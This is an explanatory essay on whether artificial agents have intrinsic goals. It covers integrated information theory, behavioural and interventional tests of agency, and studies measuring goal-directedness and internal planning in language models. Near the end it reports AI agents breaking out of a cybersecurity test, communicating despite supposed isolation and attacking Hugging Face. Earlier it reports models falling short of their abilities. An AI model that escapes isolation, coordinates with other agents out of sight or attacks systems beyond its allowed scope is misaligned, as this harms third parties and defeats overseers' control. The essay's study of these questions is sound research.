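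The unfolding argument therefore defeats any attempt to support the integration criterion with behavioural evidence. Neither perfect performance nor flexible responses to new inputs can show that a network is integrated. If a goal is whatever explains how a system reliably brings about a result, the argument also refutes the criterion itself, because the pair with self-loops is as reliable as the recurrent pair.

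Identical behaviour does not refute the claim that a goal can matter to one system and not to its twin. Inferring identical intrinsic goals from identical outputs requires assuming that nothing about a goal depends on how a system produces its outputs, which Albantakis denies. But she has very little on which to base a difference in goals between the pair with self-loops and the recurrent pair. They have the same size, memory and output, and the pair with self-loops lacks only an influence of A on U. She has to explain why adding that influence would make it possible for anything to matter to the pair.

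## Whether organisation fixes one agent and one goal

Even if Albantakis could explain why feedback between elements matters, anyone attributing a goal to the recurrent animat would still need to establish which system has the goal and what the goal is. Samengo would let an observer decide both. But if the goal is to be intrinsic, the network's own organisation must determine them.

IIT uses its exclusion rule to address whether organisation fixes one agent. Among overlapping sets of elements, only the one with the highest Φ counts as an entity. The rule matters little in the recurrent animat, where only two elements can form a complex, but larger networks can contain several nested integrated sets.

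### Borders in a model of the yeast cell cycle

*How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems* (Marshall, Kim and colleagues, 2017) looks for such sets in a model of fission yeast, a single-celled fungus that reproduces by dividing in two. The model has nine proteins that control division, each either present or absent. At each step, a protein's input is the number of proteins present that activate it minus the number present that inhibit it. The protein is present at the next step if its input is above a threshold, absent if it is below, and unchanged if the two are equal. From the right starting state, the network goes through a sequence of nine states that matches the phases of growth and division.

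One protein only sends signals and never receives any, so it can't belong to a complex. With the network in its final state, Marshall and colleagues calculated Φ for every set of the other eight proteins. Five sets had a Φ above zero, and three of these were local maxima, which roughly means that they scored higher than similar sets around them:

| Set | Φ |
|---|---|
| All eight proteins | 0.431 |
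| Six of the eight | 0.001 |
| Three of those six | 0.090 |

Under the exclusion rule, only the set of eight is an entity. But the set of three is also important to how the network behaves. Of the 512 possible starting states, 378 lead to the final state, and holding any one of these three proteins at its final value increases that number. Marshall and colleagues predict that knocking out all three genes in real yeast would have a greater effect than the separate knockouts added together. A set of elements can therefore be worth studying as a unit even if it isn't an entity under the rule.

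They also analysed the network's "backbone", which has only the connections needed to produce the same nine states. Its eight proteins together have a Φ of zero. The largest integrated set has six proteins and is a local maximum in only three of the eight states they could analyse, whereas the full network is a local maximum in all eight. This is a closer comparison than the one between the two animats, because both versions of the yeast network go through the same internal states.

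Marshall and colleagues conclude that the full network defines and maintains its own borders. They use "maintains" to mean that the border stays in the same place as the network changes state, which is a weaker claim than saying the proteins keep one another in existence. Even this stability fails in one state outside the normal sequence, where the only local maximum has six proteins, so the entity has lost two of its members. This is a bigger problem for goals than for experiences, because an experience might last for a single step, but an agent has to exist long enough to pursue its goal. The rule does not determine whether an agent that loses two of its parts is still the same agent.

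The model also covers only a small part of a cell and leaves out the membrane. Marshall and colleagues accept that a fuller analysis might place the membrane outside the cell's causal borders, as a helpful background condition. Someone who ties agency to self-maintenance would probably take that result as evidence against the method, since the membrane is one of their clearest examples of a part of the cell.

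### Ties that give one system many values of Φ

Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, checked the smallest set from the yeast study, which Walker had also worked on. They found 244 values of Φ for its three proteins, ranging from 0 to 0.83. All of them, including the published 0.090, follow from the definition in IIT 3.0. The sets of six and eight proteins were too large to check.

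The trouble arises when IIT assigns each mechanism a single cause and a single effect. The cause is the set of elements whose past state the mechanism constrains most irreducibly. If two sets tie, IIT has no rule for choosing between them. The choice matters because the next stage of the calculation uses the chosen set's whole probability distribution as well as its score.

Hanson and Walker illustrate this with the AND/OR pair from their earlier paper, with both gates off. The AND gate constrains its own past state, the OR gate's past state, and the two together, and all three options score 1/6. There is a similar choice of effects. The gate's contribution to the structure is its score multiplied by the distance of its cause and effect distributions from the unconstrained ones:

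both elements chosen: 1/6 × (1/3 + 1/2) = 5/36

the AND gate alone chosen: 1/6 × (1/6 + 1/4) = 5/72.

One choice gives a value twice as large as the other. Following every such choice through gives 83 possible values of Φ for the pair, including zero. This also affects the critics, because their earlier argument treated the pair as an integrated system and contrasted it with a one-way system that had the same transitions.

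Of the ten published systems analysed, only the copying pair had a single value of Φ. Three of the ten could have a Φ of either zero or above zero, so the theory did not determine whether they were integrated at all.

Krohn and Ostwald had already described the problem in *Computing Integrated Information* (2016). Hanson and Walker compare four ways of dealing with ties:

| Rule for ties | Drawback |
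|---|---|
| Use the largest tied set | Sets of the same size can still tie |
| Use the smallest tied set | Sets of the same size can still tie |
| Add up the tied values | Ignores the shape of the distributions |
| Use none of the tied sets | Gives the AND/OR pair a Φ of zero |

The standard software uses the largest set. That rule gave a single value for all ten systems, but it failed for three connected gates that each switch on when at least two of their three inputs are on.

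Hanson and Walker may overstate how widely the values vary. They combine every choice for the intact system with every choice for the cut one, so some of the differences may come from changing the choice rather than from the cut. Their argument that ties must become more common as systems grow relies on a miscount. They say there are at most *n*² ways to distribute *n* equal units of probability among *n* states, but with four states there are 35 ways, not 16. Whether large networks have more ties therefore remains open.

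The recurrent animat's average Φ of 0.10 also comes from IIT 3.0, so it may be one of several permissible values. Albantakis's argument requires only that Φ be above zero, but ties can leave even that undecided. Whether they do here depends on the animat's gates, which someone could check because its core has only two elements.

### What changed between IIT 3.0 and 4.0

In version 3.0, Φ both determined a system's borders and measured how much structure lay inside them. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* uses two quantities instead. A new one, φₛ or "system integrated information", determines the borders, while Φ now adds up the integrated information of the structure inside. That structure includes relations, which link mechanisms whose causes or effects overlap.

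The theory's treatment of information has also changed. In version 3.0, the calculation compares whole distributions over possible past and future states. In version 4.0, it identifies the one past state and one future state about which the system's present state carries the most information. It then measures how much of that information is lost under the least damaging division of the system into two or more parts.

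This should prevent the ties that Hanson and Walker found from affecting the borders, because φₛ does not depend on which cause one assigns to each mechanism. Other ties are still possible. Under the rule in Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), *Integrated information theory*, a region of matter counts only if its φₛ is greater than that of every region overlapping it. If a group of neighbours has the highest φₛ in a ring of identical elements, all in the same state, then the group one place further round has the same φₛ and overlaps the first, so neither counts.

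The published results for the two animats and the yeast network all use version 3.0. They would need recalculating before anyone could cite them as results of the current theory.

### Choosing a scale

To calculate Φ, one has to decide what the components are, which of their states to distinguish, and how much time to leave between steps. IIT's instruction is to consider every possibility and use whichever gives the highest value. The copying pair shows how much the time step alone can matter:

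| Steps between readings | A's state comes from | B's state comes from | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A | above zero |
| 2 | A | B | zero |
| 3 | B | A | same as for 1 step |

After two steps, each element returns to its original state, so the pair looks like two separate elements with self-loops. The instruction to use the highest value rules out two steps but leaves both one and three as options.

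The choice may not matter here, since both answers draw the border in the same place. A more serious problem, raised by Barrett and Mediano (2019) in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, is that many physical systems have no well-defined value of Phi to maximise. IIT 3.0 needs a measure of distance between states, and no measure is uniquely correct when components can have more than two states. The theory also starts by treating all states as equally likely, which is impossible for a quantity with no upper or lower limit. Finally, it assumes that a system's present state is enough to give the probabilities of its next one.

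To show how the last assumption fails, they describe a number that goes up or down by 1 at random at each step. An observer records only whether it is above some threshold. If the number is just 1 above, it has an even chance of no longer being above at the next step. If it is further up, it is certain to stay above. An observer who knows only that the number is above the threshold therefore can't calculate the chance that it will stay there without also knowing how likely each value is. The values can't all be treated as equally likely, because the number has no limits.

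The animats avoid these problems because their programmers fixed the elements, the two states and the time step, and the network's current state and input determine its next state. Brains have no such description. Barrett and colleagues say that IIT's quantities are undefined for brains and that nobody has computed them for any real physical system. Researchers can measure how varied the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse is, and this variety falls in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. Barrett and colleagues call this measure a proxy rather than an approximation because no formula links it to Φ. It can help show whether a patient is conscious, but it does not locate the borders of an entity.

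The question of scale would also return if an engineer built the feedforward animat with two-gate memory cells for its self-loops, because IIT would require the engineer to consider the gates as possible components. Barrett and colleagues go further and say that, according to IIT, every piece of matter belongs to exactly one conscious region at any moment, though most of these regions have hardly any content. On that reading, a physical feedforward animat would contain many tiny entities rather than none. Albantakis's claim that the animat is only a cascade of switches is true of its logic diagram but might not be true of the physical machine.

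### Ant colonies and slime moulds

Some living things also make it hard to say where one agent ends and another begins. In Becker's article, Albantakis gives the example of a slime mould, whose cells can live separately or fuse into one coordinated mass. She says it is unclear whether the mass is one thing or many. Daniel Polani, an artificial intelligence researcher at the University of Hertfordshire, raises the same question about ants and their colony, and about two colonies that merge.

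If someone could calculate φₛ for these cases, the exclusion rule would usually give a definite answer. If each slime mould cell scored 5 and the whole mass scored 4.9, the cells would be the entities. If the cells' interactions became slightly stronger and the mass reached 5.1, the mass would be the only entity, although the cells would behave almost exactly as before.

Barrett and colleagues think the idea behind this rule is a reasonable assumption about consciousness, though they say introspection does not make it obvious. The assumption is much less plausible for goals. A football team can be trying to win while one of its players is trying to impress a scout, and we need both goals to explain what happens on the pitch. An ant colony and its ants might also have different goals at the same time.

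Albantakis could answer that a football team experiences nothing. But then the exclusion rule, like the requirement of integration, applies to goals only if they are experiences or depend on them. Someone who rejects that view can accept all the calculations and still say that the ant and the colony both have goals.

### Two rules that agree on every training block

Even if there is exactly one agent, its organisation may not determine its goal. For example, the experimenters selected block-catching animats for "catch size 1, avoid size 3". Albantakis and colleagues point out that an animat could sort these blocks with the rule "avoid when both sensors are on, otherwise follow". Both rules give the right answer for every block the animats evolved with. But an animat using the sensor rule would also follow a block of size 2, which the experimenters' rule does not cover.

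What follows is an illustration, not a report of how the evolved animats behave. Suppose that a block drifts to the right over an animat that is keeping still. Its sensors would give these readings:

| Block | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size 1 | left on | both off | right on | both off | both off |
| Size 2 | left on | left on | right on | right on | both off |
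| Size 3 | left on | left on | both on | right on | right on |

An animat that waited for both sensors to come on would treat size 2 like size 1. Another animat might avoid any block that kept the same sensor on for two steps in a row, and it would treat size 2 like size 3. Both would sort the training blocks correctly.

A behavioural test could tell them apart. A block of size 2 gives 32 trials, one for each combination of starting position and direction of drift. A motionless animat would catch the block in 8 of them, so an animat that caught all 32 or none would clearly be responding to the blocks.

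Someone who inspected the gates could use their logic tables to work out the result of all 32 trials, or of any other sequence of sensor readings, without running them. The tables would also help them think of new tests. For example, two blocks of size 1 with a one-unit gap between them would turn on both sensors together. An animat using the "both sensors" rule would move away from them, even though it follows each block when it falls alone. Someone who had tested the animat only with single blocks might never think of trying this.

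This is an advantage, but an experimenter could also observe all the behaviour that the gates predict here. The gates, like the history of selection, do not settle whether the animat wants only blocks of size 1 or any narrow block, so following a block of size 2 could be a mistake or a success. The same network also fits a third description, in which the animat is trying to keep its two sensors from being on together and its goal is not about blocks at all.

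In some machines, inspection helps to identify a target. Turning a thermostat's dial changes the temperature at which the room settles while everything else works as before, so an engineer can point to the dial as the part that sets the target. A network with two hidden elements may have no such part, because the same elements have to store information about the past, recognise the block and direct the movement.

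### Separating goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They treat an agent's behaviour π as the result of a reward R, which represents what it wants, and a planner *p*, which turns what it wants into actions:

π = p(R).

The planner need not be a good one, so it can include the agent's mistakes. An observer sees only π and has to work out both of the other terms. If an animat follows narrow blocks and avoids wide ones, at least three explanations fit:

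| What the animat wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| To catch narrow blocks and avoid wide ones | Always takes the best action |
| To avoid narrow blocks and catch wide ones | Always takes the worst action |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule |

These explanations predict the same movement in every situation, so no test with new blocks can decide between them. For example, the earlier Bayesian calculation for the block-catcher gave equal weight to the intended goal and to the opposite goal combined with constant error.

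Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we cannot reject the second explanation for being too complicated. Explanations like these are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour, and often simpler than the one we would consider correct. For example, a person who wants to be healthy but smokes has a goal and a weakness, and describing both takes more words than saying that she wants to smoke. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the agent beyond what its behaviour can show.

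Their proof concerns behaviour, so it leaves open whether wiring could decide the matter. Wiring can rule out some explanations. If a network calculated a score for every possible move before acting, we would have good reason to reject the idea that it followed a fixed rule without comparing anything. But suppose it always chose the move with the lowest score. The calculation alone would not show whether the score measures how bad each move is, in which case the network is choosing the best move, or how good each move is, in which case it is choosing the worst.

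Under the selected-effects account, history can settle this question, and an observer can choose whichever description is most useful. Albantakis cannot rely on history or an observer, because both are outside the system, so she has to find the difference between success and failure in the network's own structure.

### Looking for meaning inside the structure

Albantakis admits that her essay does not show where meaning lies in a cause-effect structure. She discussed the problem on the FQxI forum with Szangolies, whose prize-winning essay proposed a different way that meaning could arise inside a system.

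Szangolies started from the regress that follows if a symbol in the brain needs an inner reader. The mathematician John von Neumann had solved a similar problem about machines that build copies of themselves. Such a machine seems to need a complete description of itself, which would have to contain a description of the description, and so on. Von Neumann avoided this by having the machine use one set of instructions twice. It first follows them to build a new machine, then copies them without interpreting them and gives the copy to the new machine. Szangolies suggested that patterns of brain activity could reproduce in this way. Such a pattern would be both a symbol and its own reader, and signals from the senses would influence which patterns survived.

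Albantakis replied that she shared his premise that meaning must be intrinsic, and that in IIT a mechanism's constraints on the past and future correspond to his replicators. A self-reading pattern explains how there can be a reader without a regress, but the pattern reads how to build itself. If it is about a block because blocks helped it to survive, its meaning depends partly on history. Albantakis does not rely on history, but she told him that IIT still had to show that the rest of a structure can "lock in" the meaning of one mechanism. She said work on the experience of space was in progress.

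Barrett and colleagues describe a later result of that work. In a row of three elements, A, B and C, where only neighbours are connected, A and B can form a mechanism together, and so can B and C, or all three. A and C cannot form one without B, because separating them cuts no connection. In a large grid, the mechanisms therefore correspond to connected patches. These patches overlap and contain one another as regions of the visual field do, and IIT identifies this pattern with the experience of space. If this is right, a structure can specify something like "here is next to there" without referring to anything outside itself.

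Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024), in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, extend the approach to objects of perception. They built two networks of 13 elements with the same architecture. Both have eight elements that register a stimulus, four that detect patterns of five neighbouring inputs, and one that responds if any detector is on. Only the detectors' preferred patterns differ:

| Active inputs in the middle of the pattern | First network | Second network |
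|---|---|---|
| One | no response | responds |
| Two | responds | no response |
| Three | responds | responds |

An experimenter who presented only patterns with three active inputs could not tell the networks apart, just as one who used only blocks of sizes 1 and 3 could not tell which of the two ways of sorting was in use.

On this account, a stimulus does not carry a meaning into the network. It triggers a state, and the network's connections determine what that state means. *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) gives the example of a burning house, which has a similar meaning for someone who sees it, imagines it or dreams it. To measure how far a stimulus brought about a mechanism's state, Mayner and colleagues use

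t = log₂(p ÷ q) ÷ log₂(1 ÷ q),

where *p* is the probability of that state after the stimulus and *q* is its average probability over all possible stimuli. If the stimulus does not make the state more likely, *t* is zero. Suppose that an element comes on after a quarter of all stimuli. If a particular stimulus always turns it on, *t* is 1. If that stimulus turns it on only half the time, *t* is 0.5.

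They then define "matching" to describe how well a network suits an environment. To calculate it, one measures the richness and variety of the structures triggered by a sequence of stimuli from the environment, then subtracts the same measure for random stimuli. A high score means that the environment triggers more of the network's own meanings than random stimuli do. Albantakis had rejected correlations with the world as a source of meaning when she discussed *R*, but here they help explain how meanings that arise inside a system come to fit what is outside.

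IIT has a possible answer to the size-2 problem. Because its analysis covers every possible state of a network, it can assign different structures to two networks that behave identically with every training block. However, it could also distinguish two networks that behave identically with blocks of every size. One would then need a reason to think they have different goals and not just different ways of pursuing the same one.

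The recurrent animat is also far simpler than these examples. The first of Mayner and colleagues' networks has 115 mechanisms and 54,432 relations between them when all its elements are off, whereas the animat's core has at most three mechanisms. Mayner and colleagues treat their networks as parts of larger complexes and do not test whether each has the highest φₛ in every state, so they explore what a structure could mean without first establishing which system that meaning would belong to.

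Even a complete account of these meanings would not establish a goal, because a goal requires a preference, and a network can distinguish narrow blocks from wide ones without preferring either. Swapping the recurrent animat's motors would reverse its response to blocks. But because the motors lie outside its complex, the structure of its two hidden elements in any given state would stay the same. That structure therefore can't contain a preference for catching blocks over avoiding them. It might contain some other preference, but IIT would have to explain what makes one state better than another for the system. Barrett and colleagues doubt that the theory can capture the capacity for suffering, which is one of the clearest ways things can go badly for someone.

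## What follows for attributing goals to artificial agents

Both animats exist only as computer programs, as do the artificial agents that now write software and search the web. This hardly matters to someone who attributes goals on the basis of behaviour or a history of selection. On a view based on IIT, however, it changes the conclusion even about the recurrent animat, because IIT assigns Φ to physical things rather than programs.

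### Integration belongs to the machine

According to IIT, a computer that simulated a conscious brain in full detail would not become conscious by doing so, because the simulated brain's Φ would be only virtual. *Consciousness* compares this to simulating a giant star, which does not bend space-time around the computer. By the same reasoning, the recurrent animat's average Φ of 0.10 is the value that a physical network with its wiring would have, and the laboratory computer does not acquire it by running the program. Strictly speaking, then, the recurrent animat meets Albantakis's necessary condition only as a design for a physical network.

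*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall, Albantakis and colleagues, 2024) analyses pairs of systems made of simple on/off units. In each pair, a basic stored-program computer simulates the other system and reproduces its function completely. In one pair, described in *Only what exists can cause* (2022), the simulated system has four logic gates, which form a single complex. The computer has 117 gates, and its integrated information as a whole is zero.

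The difference arises because the four gates act on one another directly, while the computer stores their states in memory as data, along with the rules for updating them. To advance the simulation by one step, it fetches the states, applies the rules and writes back the results. Memory cells that represent different gates need not be wired to each other, because any influence between them can pass through circuits that would do the same job for other programs. This fits Findlay and colleagues' further result that the conclusion does not depend on what the simulated system does.

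For full-sized computers, the claim is only an expectation, since nobody has computed IIT's quantities for any real physical system, as Barrett and colleagues pointed out. *Consciousness* predicts that these computers would split into many small complexes with low Φ, because each element of a digital circuit has few inputs and outputs. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) also predicts that a physical computer would break down into many parts, whatever software it runs.

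If the expectation is right, Φ can't help decide which AI models are candidates for having goals. A machine gets the same verdict whether it runs the recurrent animat, the feedforward animat, a language model or a spreadsheet. But the verdict on a single model could change if engineers moved it to other hardware, because IIT does not require biology, and *What we are is more than what we do* accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure like ours would be conscious. The model would give the same answers before and after the move, so the unfolding argument applies to changes of hardware as well as changes of network.

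The philosopher David Chalmers has asked why IIT rules out consciousness in ordinary computers, given that it describes systems as a kind of automaton that a computer can run. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) replies that, under IIT, causal power depends on physical connections and not on what the hardware runs at a higher level. One could object that an outside observer still chooses to treat the hardware elements as the units. IIT is meant to remove that choice by requiring us to try every possible set of units and use the one with the highest value, but nobody can do this for a modern chip.

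*Only what exists can cause* draws a stronger conclusion. If the computer does not exist as a whole for itself, it cannot cause anything, and a causal analysis would find only many separate links between parts such as the transistors of a memory register. On that view, no agent running on such a computer ever causes its own actions. This is hard to reconcile with the animat studies. When Juel and colleagues traced an animat's move to its hidden elements, they analysed the network's logic, not the transistors of the computer that ran it, and their results were informative about the animat. Someone who wants to know why a software agent deleted a file also needs an answer at the level of the agent's logic.

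### A one-way network that reads its own writing

Many current agents are built around a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models. It receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Signals pass through a fixed stack of layers, in which each position can draw on information from earlier positions, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

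Within one pass through a language model, signals never return to an earlier layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore classes the pass as non-recurrent, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) adds that nothing persists between passes except the text. Programs also save intermediate results to avoid repeating work, but could recompute them from the text.

The text a model writes can serve as its memory. Suppose a model has to keep track of whether someone has flipped a switch an odd or an even number of times. It writes "odd" after the first flip, and after each later flip it reads the last word it wrote and writes the other one. The network itself has no loop, but the model can store a bit this way for as long as it can read its last answer, much as an element with a self-loop can.

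*From cacophony to hierarchy* calls this "a very shallow form of iteration" and contrasts it with processing in which many levels constrain one another at the same time. The loop's importance also depends on where one draws the agent's border. If the text is part of the agent, the last layer affects what the first layer receives on the next pass, so a diagram of the agent contains feedback. If the text is part of the environment, the loop is like the one an animat creates by moving under a block, and IIT's calculation of Φ excludes loops of that kind.

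One can't use integrated information theory (IIT) to argue that a language model lacks goals because each pass through its network runs one way, or that it might have goals because it reads its own output. Both arguments treat the software as the thing with causal structure, whereas IIT assigns that structure to the physical hardware. The chips that run a one-way network contain plenty of feedback, for instance in their memory cells, and writing a token adds no new wires between them.

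### Would the agent act differently if its actions had other effects?

A behavioural test can apply equally to software and hardware. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) count something as an agent if it would adopt a different policy were its actions to have different effects. A policy is a rule that links what a system observes to what it does. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so by this test it is not an agent.

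Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with a probability of 90%, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses only 75% of the time and slips the other way on the remaining occasions. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

An experimenter can now change either probability:

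| Cheese is on the right | Mouse goes the way it chooses | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 70% | 30% |
| 10% | 75% | 30% | 70% |
| 90% | 25% | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that wants the cheese should change its choice in the second and third cases, if it has had a chance to learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changes made before the system settles on a policy from changes made afterwards, when it can no longer respond. Their algorithms use the results of the earlier changes to work out which variables are decisions and which are the outcomes those decisions aim at.

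A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer changes.

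Both of Albantakis's animats fail this test because neither would adapt if an experimenter swapped its motors. An evolving population would probably recover over many generations, so by this test the goal lies in the process of selection.

Language models are harder to classify. Developers usually fix a model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, before releasing it. But Kenton and colleagues note that people are easy to test because one can tell them that their actions now have different consequences. One can tell a language model this too. Suppose an agent moves through a grid by typing LEFT and RIGHT, and its instructions warn that the two commands have swapped effects. If it then types the opposite commands, its behaviour has adapted without any change to its weights. A critic could say that its policy was already fixed and included a response to such warnings.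 But it would be difficult to accept this argument for the model and reject it for a well-informed person.

### How much better than chance a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea about useful prediction into a number. They start with a utility function, which scores possible outcomes. For every average score that a system could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a range of models, from a hopeless pursuer of the goal to a perfect one, that assume nothing else about how the system behaves. They then choose the model that best predicts the system and compare it with random guessing:

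MEG = average of [log π(action | observation) − log(1/n)].

MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness", π is the chosen model, and *n* is the number of available actions. For a series of decisions, one adds up the values.

Take a simpler mouse that sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also gives this move a probability of 0.8, so, with natural logarithms,

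0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50

log(1/2) ≈ −0.69

MEG ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions. A system that cannot affect the outcome scores zero.

One can apply this measure to the block-catchers by treating each trial as a choice between catching and avoiding, with a reward for the correct result. Both perfect animats score 0.69 per trial. A motionless animat, which is right in 14 of every 32 trials, scores about 0.008. But an animat that got every trial wrong would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the goal. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest making the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

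A thermostat that always turns the heating on when the room is cold would also get the highest possible MEG score. MEG compares a goal's predictions with those of a model of random behaviour, whereas Orseau and colleagues compared them with those of the best description that does not mention goals. A high MEG score therefore shows that the goal predicts the behaviour well, but a description without goals might predict it equally well.

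*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises both this measure and attempts to find goals inside models, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The researcher does have to decide which variables count as choices and which goals to consider. But once those decisions are made, the difference between 0.69 and 0.008 comes from the animats, so the conclusion is too strong if it means that the score reflects only the observer.

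### Language models that don't do their best

Neither of these tests separates a lack of effort from a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to do so by asking how far a model uses the abilities it has towards a goal it has been given. Their measure is

GD = (R − R₀) ÷ (R* − R₀),

where *R* is the model's average result, R₀ the result of acting at random, and R* the result it would get if it made full use of its abilities. If random choices produced a tower of 15 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would produce one of 19 cm, and the model built one of 18 cm, GD would be 3/4.

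The models worked in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. One task was to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, and others were to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues tested the necessary skills separately, such as measuring one block, and then simulated what a model with those skills could achieve. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

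Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more. Long conversations did not fully explain the shortfall, since the Gemini models generally did better when the experimenters took them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation.

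The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks, so Everitt and colleagues call goal-directedness an intrinsic property of a model, meaning that it is fairly stable from task to task. This is unrelated to Albantakis's sense of an intrinsic goal. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved the towers it built, but they still fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

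The measure covers only the goal in the instructions. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. A model could therefore score low because it is pursuing another goal, not because it is less inclined to pursue goals. These models are also well over a year old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

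### Goals from training

One might identify a model's other goals by looking at what its training rewarded. The philosopher Patrick Butlin defends a version of this approach in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, arguing that systems trained by reinforcement meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. Training shapes their outputs according to how well they do over a series of interactions, in which each output affects what the system encounters next. In a program that labels photographs, by contrast, the label for one picture does not affect which picture comes next. In Butlin's view, systems that also use a model of their environment to compare possible futures before they act come closer to acting for reasons.

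A one-way network can qualify under Butlin's argument, which does not depend on feedback between a network's elements. The argument resembles the selected-effects account, but reinforcement learning changes a single network in response to its own results, whereas evolution kept or discarded whole animats. This makes the network a little more like a creature that learns from its mistakes. Once training stops, the network's results no longer change it, so it is in the same position as an animat.

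The argument gives a reason to attribute some goal to a trained system, but it leaves open which one, just as selection did with the blocks of size 2. Language models have a more complicated history than the animats, since most of them first learn to predict text and then learn from rewards. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how these influences can compete. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal square in a grid. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door and left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the model's wasted moves were towards the key.

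Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text to associate keys with progress in games. If so, its training history explains the detour. But we can't tell from that history alone whether the model wanted the key or was following a habit left over from training, since both would produce the same moves.

### Plans inside trained networks

Looking inside the network can narrow the possibilities. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. Planning matters because the player can't pull a box out of a corner. The network learned from rewards, without being given a planning procedure or a model of the game.

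Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, known as probes, on the network's activity. For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together these predictions form a route. The researchers then changed the activity so that it represented a different route, and the network tended to follow that one. The network therefore used the represented route to choose its moves. A probe alone could not have shown this, because a network may carry information that it never uses, which is the reason Albantakis gave against decoding.

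Arghal and colleagues looked for something similar in their language model. They used a probe to reconstruct the model's representation of the grid, including its own position and the goal's. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. Another probe used the model's activity just before it answered to predict its next move, and was right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Activity from before the model began to reason predicted the next five moves better, and a probe using it got all five right in 7% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

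They used the reconstructed grids to test whether the model's bad moves came from mistakes about the world. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one. A move that fits a mistaken map is evidence of a false belief rather than a different goal, so this result bears on Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating goals from errors. But some of these matches must be luck, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is right. The real grid also explained the model's moves slightly better overall, at about 87% compared with 83% for the reconstructed one.

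The evidence that the model used these maps is weaker than in the Sokoban study. Arghal and colleagues transplanted activity from runs in which the player or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choices only when they did it in all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. They call their tests preliminary and leave open whether the maps influence the model's choices.

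Experiments like these have little in common with calculating Φ, although both involve intervening on a network. Bush and colleagues worked with a program's variables and looked at activity during play, whereas IIT calculates Φ from the machine's physical parts and all their possible states. The researchers also had to decide in advance what to look for, such as the direction of a push, and their result is about boxes. Calculating Φ requires no such choice, but the value does not show what a system is trying to do. On an ordinary computer, Φ would presumably be the same before and after training, while the plan appears only through training.

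Albantakis could accept every result of the Sokoban study and still object, as she did to *R*, that the researchers supplied the meaning of the pattern they found in the network. Bush and colleagues' intervention shows that the pattern affects the network's next move, which a correlation could not show. It doesn't show that reaching the targets matters to the network, but they did not need to show that.

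### What the agents that broke into Hugging Face were after

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the opening of METR's report. noze's summary of the findings, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 of them took part in the attack.

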